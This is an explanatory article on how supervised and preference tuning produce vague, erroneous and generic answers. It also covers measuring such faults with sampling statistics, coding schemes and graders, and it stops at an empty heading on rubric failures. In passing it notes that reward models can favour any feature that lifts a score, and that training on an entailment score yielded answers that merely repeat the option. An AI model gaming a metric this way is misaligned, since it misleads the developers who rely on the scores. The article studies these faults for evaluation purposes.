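# Failure modes of supervised and preference-tuned language models on open-ended generation

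## What supervised and preference tuning teach a model, and what they leave out

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities it learned from existing text. To build a chat assistant, developers train a model on a very large body of documents and then usually tune it twice, first on example answers and then on judgments of which of two answers is better. Tuning turns a program that continues documents into one that answers questions, but it leaves faults that matter most on open-ended tasks such as advice, explanation and fiction, which have many acceptable answers and no answer key. On these tasks, tuned models tend to answer vaguely, state and repeat false claims, and write much the same thing each time.

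The training objectives for supervised and preference tuning explain much of what these stages teach a model and what they leave out. Each objective has a term for what the developers supplied, which is example responses in supervised tuning and preference judgments in preference tuning, but no term for several other things they presumably wanted.

### The base model, sampling and temperature

The small pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $m$ tokens is therefore a product:

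$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ is its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), $y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the answer, and $y_{<j}$ is the part of the answer before it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) starts from this expression and uses it for both tuning stages.

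Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ so that the model gives a high probability to each next token in its training documents, which totaled more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was tuned from the same base model, answers in two sentences and stops.

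A base model also reproduces its sources' mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer may want the model to have information about the misconception, but certainly does not want the model to assert it in half of its answers on the topic, which is roughly what faithful imitation would produce.

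Sampling is the step that turns probabilities into text: the program draws the next token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. This is why the same prompt can yield different answers. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the draw is. The model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

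where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At $T=1$ the draw uses the model's own probabilities. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. At $T=0.5$ these become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and as $T$ approaches zero the program picks the first token every time. Temperatures above 1 flatten the differences. (A related setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share.) Any model will repeat itself at a low enough temperature, so a comparison of how varied two models are means little unless both ran at the same setting.

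### What supervised fine-tuning rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to reproduce example answers token by token. For one prompt $x$ with example answer $y$, the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log \pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

and training lowers its average over all the examples. Pretraining uses the same loss. The difference, as Lambert explains, is that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions. The number of examples varies a great deal. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used about ten thousand, mostly from human writers, while the Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million, mostly from other models.

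A token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so the loss pushes the model hardest on tokens that the base model found unlikely. Often these tokens belong to the manner of answering, such as stopping at the end, addressing the question or using a list, which is what the developers want to teach. But an unlikely token may also be a name or a date that the base model never learned well enough to recall, and the loss treats it the same way. Zeng and colleagues show that minimising this loss amounts to minimising the gap between the example writers' distribution of answers and the model's, so SFT is imitation in a strict sense. The loss has no term for whether the model could have supplied the fact itself. A model trained on a date it doesn't know can therefore learn to put a plausible date where a date belongs. *Stick to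 What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) classed about a fifth of the knowledge-dependent claims in one SFT dataset as unknown to the base model.

SFT data also contains no bad answers. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, point out that SFT therefore has no direct way to make a fluent falsehood less likely. It also gives no credit for a good answer that differs from the example. If the example opens with heart disease and the model would have opened, just as sensibly, with sleep, training makes the sleep opening less likely. Several examples per prompt would teach the model some of the range of good answers, but a single example gives it only one to copy.

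### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. A person or another language model picks the better answer, which people find much easier than writing a good one themselves. This ease is a large part of the method's appeal. Each comparison is stored as a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

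One way to use the triples is to train a reward model, a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ as the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "wins against", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training lowers $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, which widens the winners' lead.

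Preference tuning uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding a hundred points to both scores changes nothing, so the comparison doesn't measure whether either answer was good. Lambert similarly notes that the winning answer in preference data is often only the better of the two, and that in some pairs both answers are wrong.

The developers then tune the language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, subject to a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the SFT model. Call that copy the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is then

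$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues describe the penalty as partly a guard against collapse onto single high-reward answers. How good a guard it is depends on $\beta$ and on the scale of the scores. Take two answers that are equally likely under the reference model and whose scores differ by one point. With $\beta=1$ the solution favours the better one by 2.7 to 1. With $\beta=0.1$ it does so by about 22,000 to 1. And since $r(x,y)$ scores each answer alone, an answer identical to the previous nine earns as much as the first did.

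### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same triples without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above so that it gives the score in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because the number of possible answers is astronomical. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference of their scores, so it cancels. Now put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, and write $\Delta_\theta(y)$ for the log-probability of answer $y$ under $\pi_\theta$ minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The DPO loss for one pair is then

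$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

Each $\Delta_\theta$ is positive if the answer is more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if it is less likely. The loss falls when $\Delta_\theta$ for the preferred answer rises relative to $\Delta_\theta$ for the rejected one.

### One pair, worked through

Take the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" and two invented answers. The first is specific and correct:

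Exercise lowers the risk of heart disease. In 1953 Jeremy Morris reported that London's bus conductors, who climbed stairs all day, had less of it than the drivers, who sat. Brisk walking for 150 minutes a week is enough for most adults to benefit.

The second has a clearer layout, makes weaker claims and gets the date of the study wrong by twenty years:

> Exercise supports cardiovascular health, as a 1973 study of London bus crews showed. It can also improve mood, and it helps with weight and general fitness.

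A judge in a hurry picks the second answer because it is easier to read. That answer becomes $y_w$ in the dataset, and the first becomes $y_l$. The table shows the DPO loss with $\beta=0.1$ and made-up changes in log-probability relative to the reference model.

| State of the model | Change for the chosen answer | Change for the rejected answer | β × gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
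| Chosen up, rejected down | +10 | −10 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Both down, rejected further | −10 | −30 | 2 | 0.13 |

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The +10 in the second row might consist of +4 from the numbering and labels, +5 from phrases like "supports cardiovascular health", and +1 from "1973". Any other split with the same total gives the same loss. The update rule has the same property. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. In the formula for that step, Rafailov and colleagues find one weight per pair:

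$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat r_w=\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_w)$ and $\hat r_l=\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_l)$. The weight is large while the model still ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking comes right: here $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$ goes from 0.05 before training to about 0.01 in the second row. Tokens differ in how strongly they respond to a given update. But the judge's verdict enters only through that shared weight and its sign, which is positive for everything in the chosen answer and negative for everything in the rejected one. So training pushes up the list, the vague phrases and the wrong date together, and it pushes down the right date along with the plainer layout. A reward model trained on the pair has the same trouble,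 since it only needs some feature, any feature, that lifts the second answer's score above the first's.

The last row of the table shows a further gap, because both answers have become less likely while the loss is as low as before. Lambert reports that this happens in practice with DPO. The lost probability has to go to other answers that no judge compared, and it is not clear which.

A whole dataset carries more information than one pair. If wrong dates appear as often in rejected answers as in chosen ones, their effects on the model roughly cancel, while a feature that appears more often in chosen answers is reinforced. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from the training data of several reward models. They found that when only one of the two answers had a structured format, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. They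 also suggest that vague statements go unpenalised because they are harder to prove false. Answers with errors should be rejected more often than chosen, but only if the judges notice the errors. Chaduvula and colleagues give the example of a judge who prefers a confident, elaborate sentence naming Sydney as the capital of Australia to the bare and correct "Canberra", which leads standard DPO to reinforce the wrong answer.

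Lambert prints two explanations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, one from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT and one from the model after DPO. The SFT answer is four paragraphs of prose. The DPO answer contains similar information but is a good deal longer and uses numbered points and headed lists. This is a single prompt, but it fits the arithmetic in that DPO changed the presentation much more than the content.

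### Three faults and the tests they need

Lambert's example of a task without a right answer is a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, which he requested from two assistants. A reader may prefer one poem but has nothing to check it against. The exercise question also has no single correct answer, but nearly every sentence in an answer to it is true or false. Many open-ended tasks are like this, which is why the list of faults includes factual errors.

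A *vague answer* touches on many points but makes no claim definite enough to use or check. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example for the exercise question: "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." Their specific counterpart begins "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk." The second makes fewer points, but a doctor could dispute it. An answer can also be short and hedged without being vague. For example, "Exercise probably lowers the risk of colon cancer" is definite enough to look up.

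A *persistent factual error* is a false claim that returns when someone repeats or rewords the question, or that survives tuning. Suppose a model answers that exercise turns fat into muscle, but these are different tissues and neither becomes the other. If the claim appears in one of twenty answers, it may be an accident of sampling. If it returns when the question is reworded as "How does working out change the body?", or if both the base and tuned models produce it, the cause lies in the model's parameters, and sampling another answer will not remove it.

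*Generic output* is text that would fit many other prompts, or that closely resembles the model's other answers to the same prompt. An example of the first kind is "Regular exercise is a simple and powerful way to improve your quality of life", which would work just as well if "regular exercise" were replaced with "good sleep", "a healthy diet" or "meditation". An example of the second is ten answers to a question about exercise that all cover the heart, weight, mood and sleep in that order.

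These faults need different tests. A reader can find vagueness in a single text by asking what would make each statement false, or what anyone could do with it. Finding a false claim takes a source outside the text, because "1953" and "1973" read equally well in a sentence about bus crews. Generic output may only be noticeable when someone compares many answers, from one prompt or from several, since any one of them can be accurate, specific and well written.

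Answers can score well on a test for one fault because they have another. A fact-checker would find no errors in the vague answer above, so a model that learned to write that way would seem to have become more accurate. Raising the temperature makes answers more varied, but some of the added variety may be mistakes.

Lambert describes a further stage of reinforcement learning that current models often go through. It rewards the model for checkable answers, such as a correct result in mathematics, or for meeting the separate criteria of a rubric. This stage can weaken or strengthen any of the three faults, so a fault in a finished model need not come from SFT or preference tuning.

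## Collecting outputs and naming the faults

One bad answer is weak evidence about a model because it may be an accident of sampling, and it doesn't show which training stage caused the fault. A diagnosis needs many answers from each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one point in its training), all to the same prompts. Readers review these answers without knowing which checkpoint produced each one before deciding what to count.

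### Prompts and checkpoints

A fault rate describes a model on a particular population of prompts, so the prompts should come from real use, preferably from a random sample of the model's own logs. If the model has no users, a public collection of conversations can be used instead. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, drew 1,000 prompts from one such collection, WildChat, to look for differences between pairs of models, then tested what they found on 500 held-out prompts. One pair was a small Qwen model and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The comparison revealed both the bad advice and a side effect, which was that the copy's answers averaged 68 tokens while the original's averaged 496. In another pair, a Gemma model had been fine-tuned to assume that the user was a woman. The comparison missed this because few WildChat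 prompts would reveal such an assumption. Instead, it showed that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter and less detailed answers.

A general sample of prompts finds widespread faults but often misses those tied to a topic. If users complain about medical answers, it makes sense to add a set of medical prompts, but its results should stay separate because the fault rate on prompts chosen to expose problems is not the rate users encounter.

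The base, SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints, and any later ones, should all answer every prompt. Without the intermediate checkpoints, a comparison can reveal a fault but not which training stage introduced it. The base model may follow a question with more questions, but putting the prompt between the words "Question" and "Response" usually gets an answer. Running the tuned checkpoints in both this format and their usual chat format shows how much of any difference between checkpoints comes from the format.

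### Settings, and two sets of answers

All checkpoints should run with the same temperature, top-p, system instructions and maximum length, preferably the settings users get. The length limit is easy to overlook, but if it cuts an answer off before it reaches the details, the answer looks vague for a reason unrelated to training.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the low temperature is itself the object of study. In Miller's example, a model takes a true/false test, and its chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, the variance of the expected scores between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model gets each question right every time or wrong every time, and this variance triples to 1/4. Repeated sampling can average out the noise at temperature 1, but only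 more questions can reduce the error from the variance added at temperature 0. Similarly, a prompt that draws a vague answer six times in ten might draw one every time at temperature 0.

The collection has two parts. The first has one answer to each of several hundred prompts, to estimate how often a fault occurs. The second has about twenty answers to each of a dozen prompts, to show whether a false claim recurs and how similar the answers are. Measuring that similarity and comparing it across checkpoints requires separate methods. The repeated answers should stay out of the rate estimate because they would add about 240 answers from only a dozen prompts, giving those prompts too much weight.

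### How many prompts are enough

Suppose readers mark 60 vague answers among one answer each to 200 independent prompts. The estimated rate is 30 per cent. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to the luck of the draw, is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{200}}\approx 0.032$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of prompts. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 6 points, so the rate on all such prompts plausibly lies between 24 and 36 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. The interval doesn't cover mistakes by the readers.

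Comparing two checkpoints prompt by prompt makes better use of the data than treating their results as separate surveys. Suppose preference tuning reduces the number of vague answers from 60 to 44, a fall of 8 points. With the results treated as separate surveys, the margin on the difference is 8.6 points, so the fall could be due to chance. But if 30 prompts drew vague answers from both checkpoints, 30 from only the SFT checkpoint and 14 from only the preference-tuned checkpoint, then working from the difference on each prompt, as Miller recommends, cuts the margin to 6.4 points, which is less than the fall.

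Now suppose the 200 answers were five answers to each of 40 prompts. Some prompts invite vagueness. If the model answers "How can I be happier?" with platitudes once, it will probably do so again, and the fifth answer adds little to the first four. Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) credits to Kish:

$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts on answers to the same prompt. Dividing the total number of answers by DEFF gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

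| Correlation ρ | Meaning for one prompt's five answers | Equivalent independent answers | Margin around 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Verdicts are unrelated | 200 | ±6.4 points |
| 0.5 | Verdicts often match | 67 | ±11.0 points |
| 1 | All five get the same verdict | 40 | ±14.2 points |

The standard error can be calculated without guessing $\rho$. Miller's method takes the share of vague answers for each prompt and computes the standard error from those 40 shares. A Python library, *evalci* (2026), instead resamples whole groups, drawing prompts at random with replacement and keeping all the answers to each prompt drawn. With few groups, such corrections can understate the error. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, so 40 prompts is slightly too few.

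In an example where difficulty is spread evenly across prompts, Miller finds that a second answer per prompt cuts the variance by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Since readers' time is usually the scarce resource, it is better to have them read answers to new prompts than extra answers to the same ones.

It also matters whether a count is of prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful behaviour in four cases among 328 prompts. Read as a rate per prompt, that gives an interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But the developers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so the rate per response, which is the rate a user encounters, can't be calculated. Storing one row per response, with the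 prompt's identifier, avoids the problem.

### Blind reading and fault categories

Before anyone reads the answers, a script should shuffle them and replace each checkpoint's name with a random code. Otherwise, a reader who expects preference tuning to make answers vaguer will find vagueness in them. Blinding is never complete, because headings and numbered lists often reveal which answers are preference-tuned, but stripping the formatting from the readers' copy helps. It also helps to ask readers occasionally to guess the checkpoint. If they often guess correctly, their other judgments may reflect what they expect from each checkpoint. Mixing in a few human-written answers without telling readers shows how often they complain about ordinary writing.

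Readers first write free notes, a step researchers call open coding. On the exercise question, these might be "supports health, but how?", "check the date of the bus study" or "same four headings again". They then merge notes that describe the same thing into codes, and write a codebook with a definition and an example for each. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures in coding assistants, started with faults reported in earlier papers and added new codes as cases turned up. Each case could carry several codes. Two new annotators trained by labelling 100 cases together, and the researchers later merged related codes, so that infinite loops and memory leaks, for example, both became "resource exhaustion". A similar procedure works for prose. Readers can start with codes for vagueness, factual errors and generic output, as long as they may add others.

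Language models can also do the first pass of naming faults. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) had five models independently code failures in long research reports, then combined their codes. But a model may overlook faults that its own writing shares, so people should still read a sample.

To find out whether the codes mean the same thing to different people, two readers label the same answers separately. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa,

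$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *TeXFix-Bench* (2026), two people labelled 168 faults in document source code without a shared codebook. They agreed on 41 per cent where chance would give 11, so kappa was only 0.34. The main cause was that one had used 22 labels and the other 120, and merging synonyms afterwards couldn't repair that. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025) did better by building its codes on 725 pieces of model reasoning and testing them on 425 others, where kappa was 0.71. Even then the new material required an extra code. The test has to use answers that played no part in writing the codebook, or it will partly measure how well the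 readers remember their discussions.

Kappa can be low when a fault is rare, even if two readers agree on most answers. Suppose that out of 100 answers, both readers flag two, each flags four more alone, and neither flags the other 90. They agree on 92 per cent, but kappa is 0.29. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports plain percentage agreement (78 per cent) for this reason. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.91 here. But the readers agreed on only two of the ten answers that either of them flagged, which is what matters to someone looking for faults. It is therefore safest to publish all four counts (flagged by both, by only the first reader, by only the second, and by neither). The same study found that its annotators agreed less about the causes of failures (65 per cent) than on average. Readers of model answers should likewise record what is wrong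 with the text and leave it to later experiments to identify the training stage responsible.

### The slop taxonomy

"Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text of the kind people associate with AI. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people who work in writing, linguistics, language technology, philosophy and related fields to define slop and list its characteristics. They coded the replies until no new codes appeared. Relevance came up in nine replies, factuality and repetition in seven each, coherence in six, density in five and templatedness (formulaic structure) in two.

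Five professional copy-editors then tried the codes on ten news articles and ten short answers to search queries. They first judged whether each text was slop overall and then highlighted the offending passages. When they met to compare results, they disagreed mostly about terminology and about whether to label every fault or only the worst. Three of them went on to label the full set, with 45 articles and 10 answers in common to measure agreement. The table gives the results for the final codes, after three rounds of discussion.

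| Code | Typical complaint | Kappa | AC1 | Automatic measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Many words, little information | 0.17 | 0.55 | Predictability of the words; ideas per word |
| Relevance | Misses the point of the question | 0.17 | 0.24 | None reliable |
| Factuality | False or invented claims | 0.18 | 0.75 | None reliable |
| Bias | One-sided, or lacks a needed viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.73 | Share of subjective words |
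| Structure | Repetition and templatedness | 0.13 | 0.15 | Compressibility; recurring grammatical patterns |
| Coherence | Hard to follow | 0.11 | 0.51 | None reliable |
| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or ill-suited style | 0.01 | 0.24 | Partial: length and readability formulas |

Shaib and colleagues treat an AC1 above 0.5 as dependable, a standard that density, factuality, bias and coherence would meet. That threshold seems generous, because the AC1 for density was 0.94 between the first and second annotators but only 0.23 between the first and third. The third annotator highlighted about 13 passages per article and the second about four, so the editors evidently still disagreed about how much to mark. They agreed more on which passages to mark, with between 64 and 80 per cent of highlighted text overlapping, depending on the pair.

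The editors hardly agreed on whether a text was slop overall, with kappas from −0.12 to 0.11. Shaib and colleagues attribute this partly to the label being rare, but the editors applied it to 36 per cent of articles, and AC1, which is less sensitive to rare labels, was also low, at 0.07 to 0.21. A single verdict of "slop" or "bad" is therefore an unreliable measure, and counting specific complaints is somewhat better.

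Automatic measures exist mostly for the surface of a text. For example, a repetitive text compresses into a smaller file, and a program can count recurring sequences of grammatical categories. Structure has the most direct measures of any code, but the editors' agreement on it (AC1) was the lowest. The best feature set tested for predicting the overall verdict contained only grammatical features and reached an AUC of 0.68. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen slop text scores higher than a randomly chosen other text, so guessing gives 0.5. LLM judges did little better than chance at predicting the same verdict.

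The taxonomy also makes vague answers harder to diagnose because it splits vagueness between two codes. Shaib and colleagues merged an early code for vagueness into density, but when they added examples from another dataset, they filed "lack of specificity and detail" under relevance. Anyone who adopts these codes should restore vagueness as a separate code, since a short, relevant answer can still be vague.

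### Letting a program propose the differences

Some differences between checkpoints are too thinly spread for readers to notice. In May 2026 Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, published a method for finding them. It works as follows:

1. The program groups prompts by topic and collects answers to each prompt from both models.
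2. For each group, a strong language model reads about 20 answers from each model and describes the difference in words. This description is the hypothesis.
3. A cheaper model, the discriminator, receives the hypothesis and one new answer with its prompt, without being told which model wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the first model.
4. After 80 to 400 such judgments, a statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two models better than chance.

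The new answers come from prompts that played no part in forming the hypothesis, because a description can fit 20 examples by accident. Testing many hypotheses also makes false positives more likely. At the usual 5 per cent level, two or three of 50 tests would pass by luck even if the models were identical. Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the results by strength and sets stricter limits for the top ranks. With 50 tests, the strongest result needs a p-value of 0.001 or less and the tenth needs 0.01 or less. The procedure accepts every result down to the lowest-ranked one that meets its limit. On average, no more than 5 per cent of the accepted hypotheses should be false.

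To test the method, the researchers took two identical models and instructed one to adopt a known persona, such as someone interested in music. They did this for 36 personas. In every run, the method identified the persona from at least one group of prompts unrelated to it, and on average from 65 per cent of such groups. But nearly all the groups yielded an accepted hypothesis, which means that many accepted hypotheses were related to the real change without naming it.

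The finding about generic filler comes from a Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. On prompts that asked for a Wikipedia sentence to be completed, an average of 10 out of 50 hypotheses passed the statistical test. A language model then summarised the accepted hypotheses into themes, one of which was that the altered model replaced concrete facts and reasons with broad, non-committal statements. On careers in psychology, for instance, the original model gave figures and institutional details, while the altered model gave generalities and unfinished sentences. None of the accepted hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. The differences were mild (the highest AUC was 0.644), and the themes never went through the statistical test.

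The same paper also compared a base Llama model with a version trained on another model's reasoning. The trained version was more generic and invented fewer specifics, while the base model gave more detail, which was often false. Readers should therefore check every answer for both faults.

Pope and colleagues don't report a direct test of how often the method raises false alarms, which would compare two separate batches of answers from the same model. They do point out that none of 135 hypotheses about the Harry Potter model passed on prompts about values and personality. This is reassuring but indirect evidence, because the two models did differ. Across all three sets of prompts, the main discriminator accepted about ten hypotheses for the Harry Potter model, while two alternatives accepted about one and two. The main discriminator was generally more sensitive, so the others may have missed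 a real effect, but the generic filler result depends heavily on the choice of discriminator. On one set of only 817 questions, the researchers also drew at least 20 answers to each question and tested them as if they were independent. For the reason given above, this overstates the evidence.

The method is a cheap way to get suggestions, at about nine cents per hypothesis. Anyone using it to compare an SFT checkpoint with a preference-tuned one should first run the model-against-itself test, then have blind readers count how often the proposed fault appears in outputs for fresh prompts.

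### An automatic count of vacuous explanations

In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) counted faults with a program instead of using readers. They fine-tuned several models on 13,211 explanations that undergraduates had written for multiple-choice questions, and examined 5,100 explanations that one of the models, LLaMA-2-13B, produced after SFT.

| Subject | "Vacuous" | Contains a web address | Covers none of the correct answer |
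|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (Cardiff) | 83.4% | 68.8% | 12.4% |
| Biology (Sydney) | 85.4% | 44.4% | 24.2% |
| Law (Auckland) | 48.4% | 45.1% | 37.0% |
| Medicine, year 1 | 84.2% | 66.3% | 16.9% |
| Medicine, year 2 | 84.5% | 61.6% | 17.5% |

Bao and colleagues summarise this as 48 to 85 per cent of outputs being fluent but vacuous and 44 to 69 per cent containing invented citation-style URLs. The counts do not fully support either description.

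An explanation counted as vacuous if it was longer than 400 characters, or roughly 70 words, and had an entailment score below 0.05. The score comes from a small model trained to estimate the probability that one text implies another, in this case that the explanation implies the correct option. A vague explanation can score low, but so can one that argues in detail for the wrong option, or one that reaches the right option by eliminating the others without stating it. The model also processes at most 512 tokens of the two texts combined, so a conclusion at the end of a long explanation may be left out of its input.

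In the paper's own example, a question asks what is true during a sprint. The SFT model's explanation begins by ruling out an option on the grounds that glycolysis, a way of releasing energy from sugar, doesn't require oxygen. That claim is specific and easy to check, yet the explanation scored 0.001. The improved model's explanation, which says that option C is correct and repeats its wording, scored 0.943. It may well be the better explanation, but repeating the answer raises the score. Bao and colleagues report that training on this score alone produces snippets that repeat the answer.

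Law has by far the fewest "vacuous" explanations but the most that cover none of the correct answer, which makes it doubtful that its explanations are the most substantial. The measure also can't be used for most open-ended tasks, since a request for advice, for example, has no correct option to compare with the answer.

The program found web addresses by searching for text beginning with "http" or "www" and did not check whether the pages exist. Many probably don't, because a model without internet access has to produce an address from memory. Some may be real, and the students may have included links in the explanations that the model learned to imitate. Finding out would require opening each address and checking whether the page supports the claim.

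Readers who don't know which explanations the program flagged could make the count of vacuous ones more reliable with fairly little work. Using a written definition of vagueness, they would label a random hundred that the program flagged and a random hundred that it didn't. The share of vague texts in each group would show how many flags were wrong and how many vague explanations the program missed. Scoring the students' own explanations in the same way would show how much of the 48 to 85 per cent comes from the scorer rather than the model.

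## Choosing a grader and testing it

Developers need a grader to count a fault across thousands of answers, and open-ended tasks have no answer key. They can ask experts, pay crowd workers, or use a language model as a grader, called an LLM judge. An LLM judge can pick the better of two answers or grade one answer against a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria. All of these graders make mistakes, so it helps to measure how often a grader errs, and in which direction, before relying on its counts.

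### Experts, crowds and LLM judges

An expert can notice that a dose is wrong or that a legal argument leaves out the leading case. But experts are expensive, and they don't always agree, as the copy-editors in the slop study showed. Their time is probably best spent writing criteria and labelling a few hundred answers to test a cheaper grader against.

Crowd workers cost less and are more like ordinary users, so they are a reasonable choice for judging whether an answer is easy to follow. They rarely have the time or knowledge to check its claims, and a neat layout can sway their judgment.

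LLM judges can grade thousands of answers under the same instructions for very little money, but they have well-documented weaknesses. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites earlier findings that LLM judges favour one display position regardless of content, prefer longer answers and their own writing, and agree poorly with professional writers about fiction.

Asking any of these graders to choose between two answers is easier than asking for a mark out of ten, and it works well for finding out which checkpoint people prefer. It is much less useful for diagnosis because, as with the two exercise answers, the vote doesn't include a reason. If a preference-tuned checkpoint beats the SFT checkpoint in 60 per cent of comparisons, it may have become more specific or merely longer. Asking an LLM judge for its reasons helps only a little, because they are rationalisations after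 the fact, as *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) points out. To isolate one cause, researchers can rewrite answers so that each pair differs only in vagueness, or use a rubric with a criterion for each fault.

### Writing a rubric

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a good procedure for writing rubrics. Annotators read the instruction but not the answers, so that no criterion would favour an answer they already liked. They wrote two to ten yes/no questions, each about one requirement. Some requirements were implicit, such as rest stops on a walking tour for elderly visitors, which are needed even if the user doesn't mention them. Two people each wrote a rubric independently, and a senior reviewer kept what they agreed on.

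Rao and Callison-Burch's software, also called Autorubric, then applies the rubric with a separate call to the judge for each criterion, so that a good impression on one doesn't affect its judgment of the next. The judge may reply that it cannot assess a criterion, and it must give a short explanation citing evidence from the answer. If a criterion has several levels, the program shuffles their order.

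Yes/no questions seem easier for a judge than scales. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87 per cent of the time on a yes/no question about factual accuracy, but only 38 to 58 per cent of the time on four graded criteria, including specificity. Its grades were usually within one step of the reference. There was only one yes/no question, and it covered a different subject from the graded criteria, which may explain some of the gap.

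### How rubrics fail

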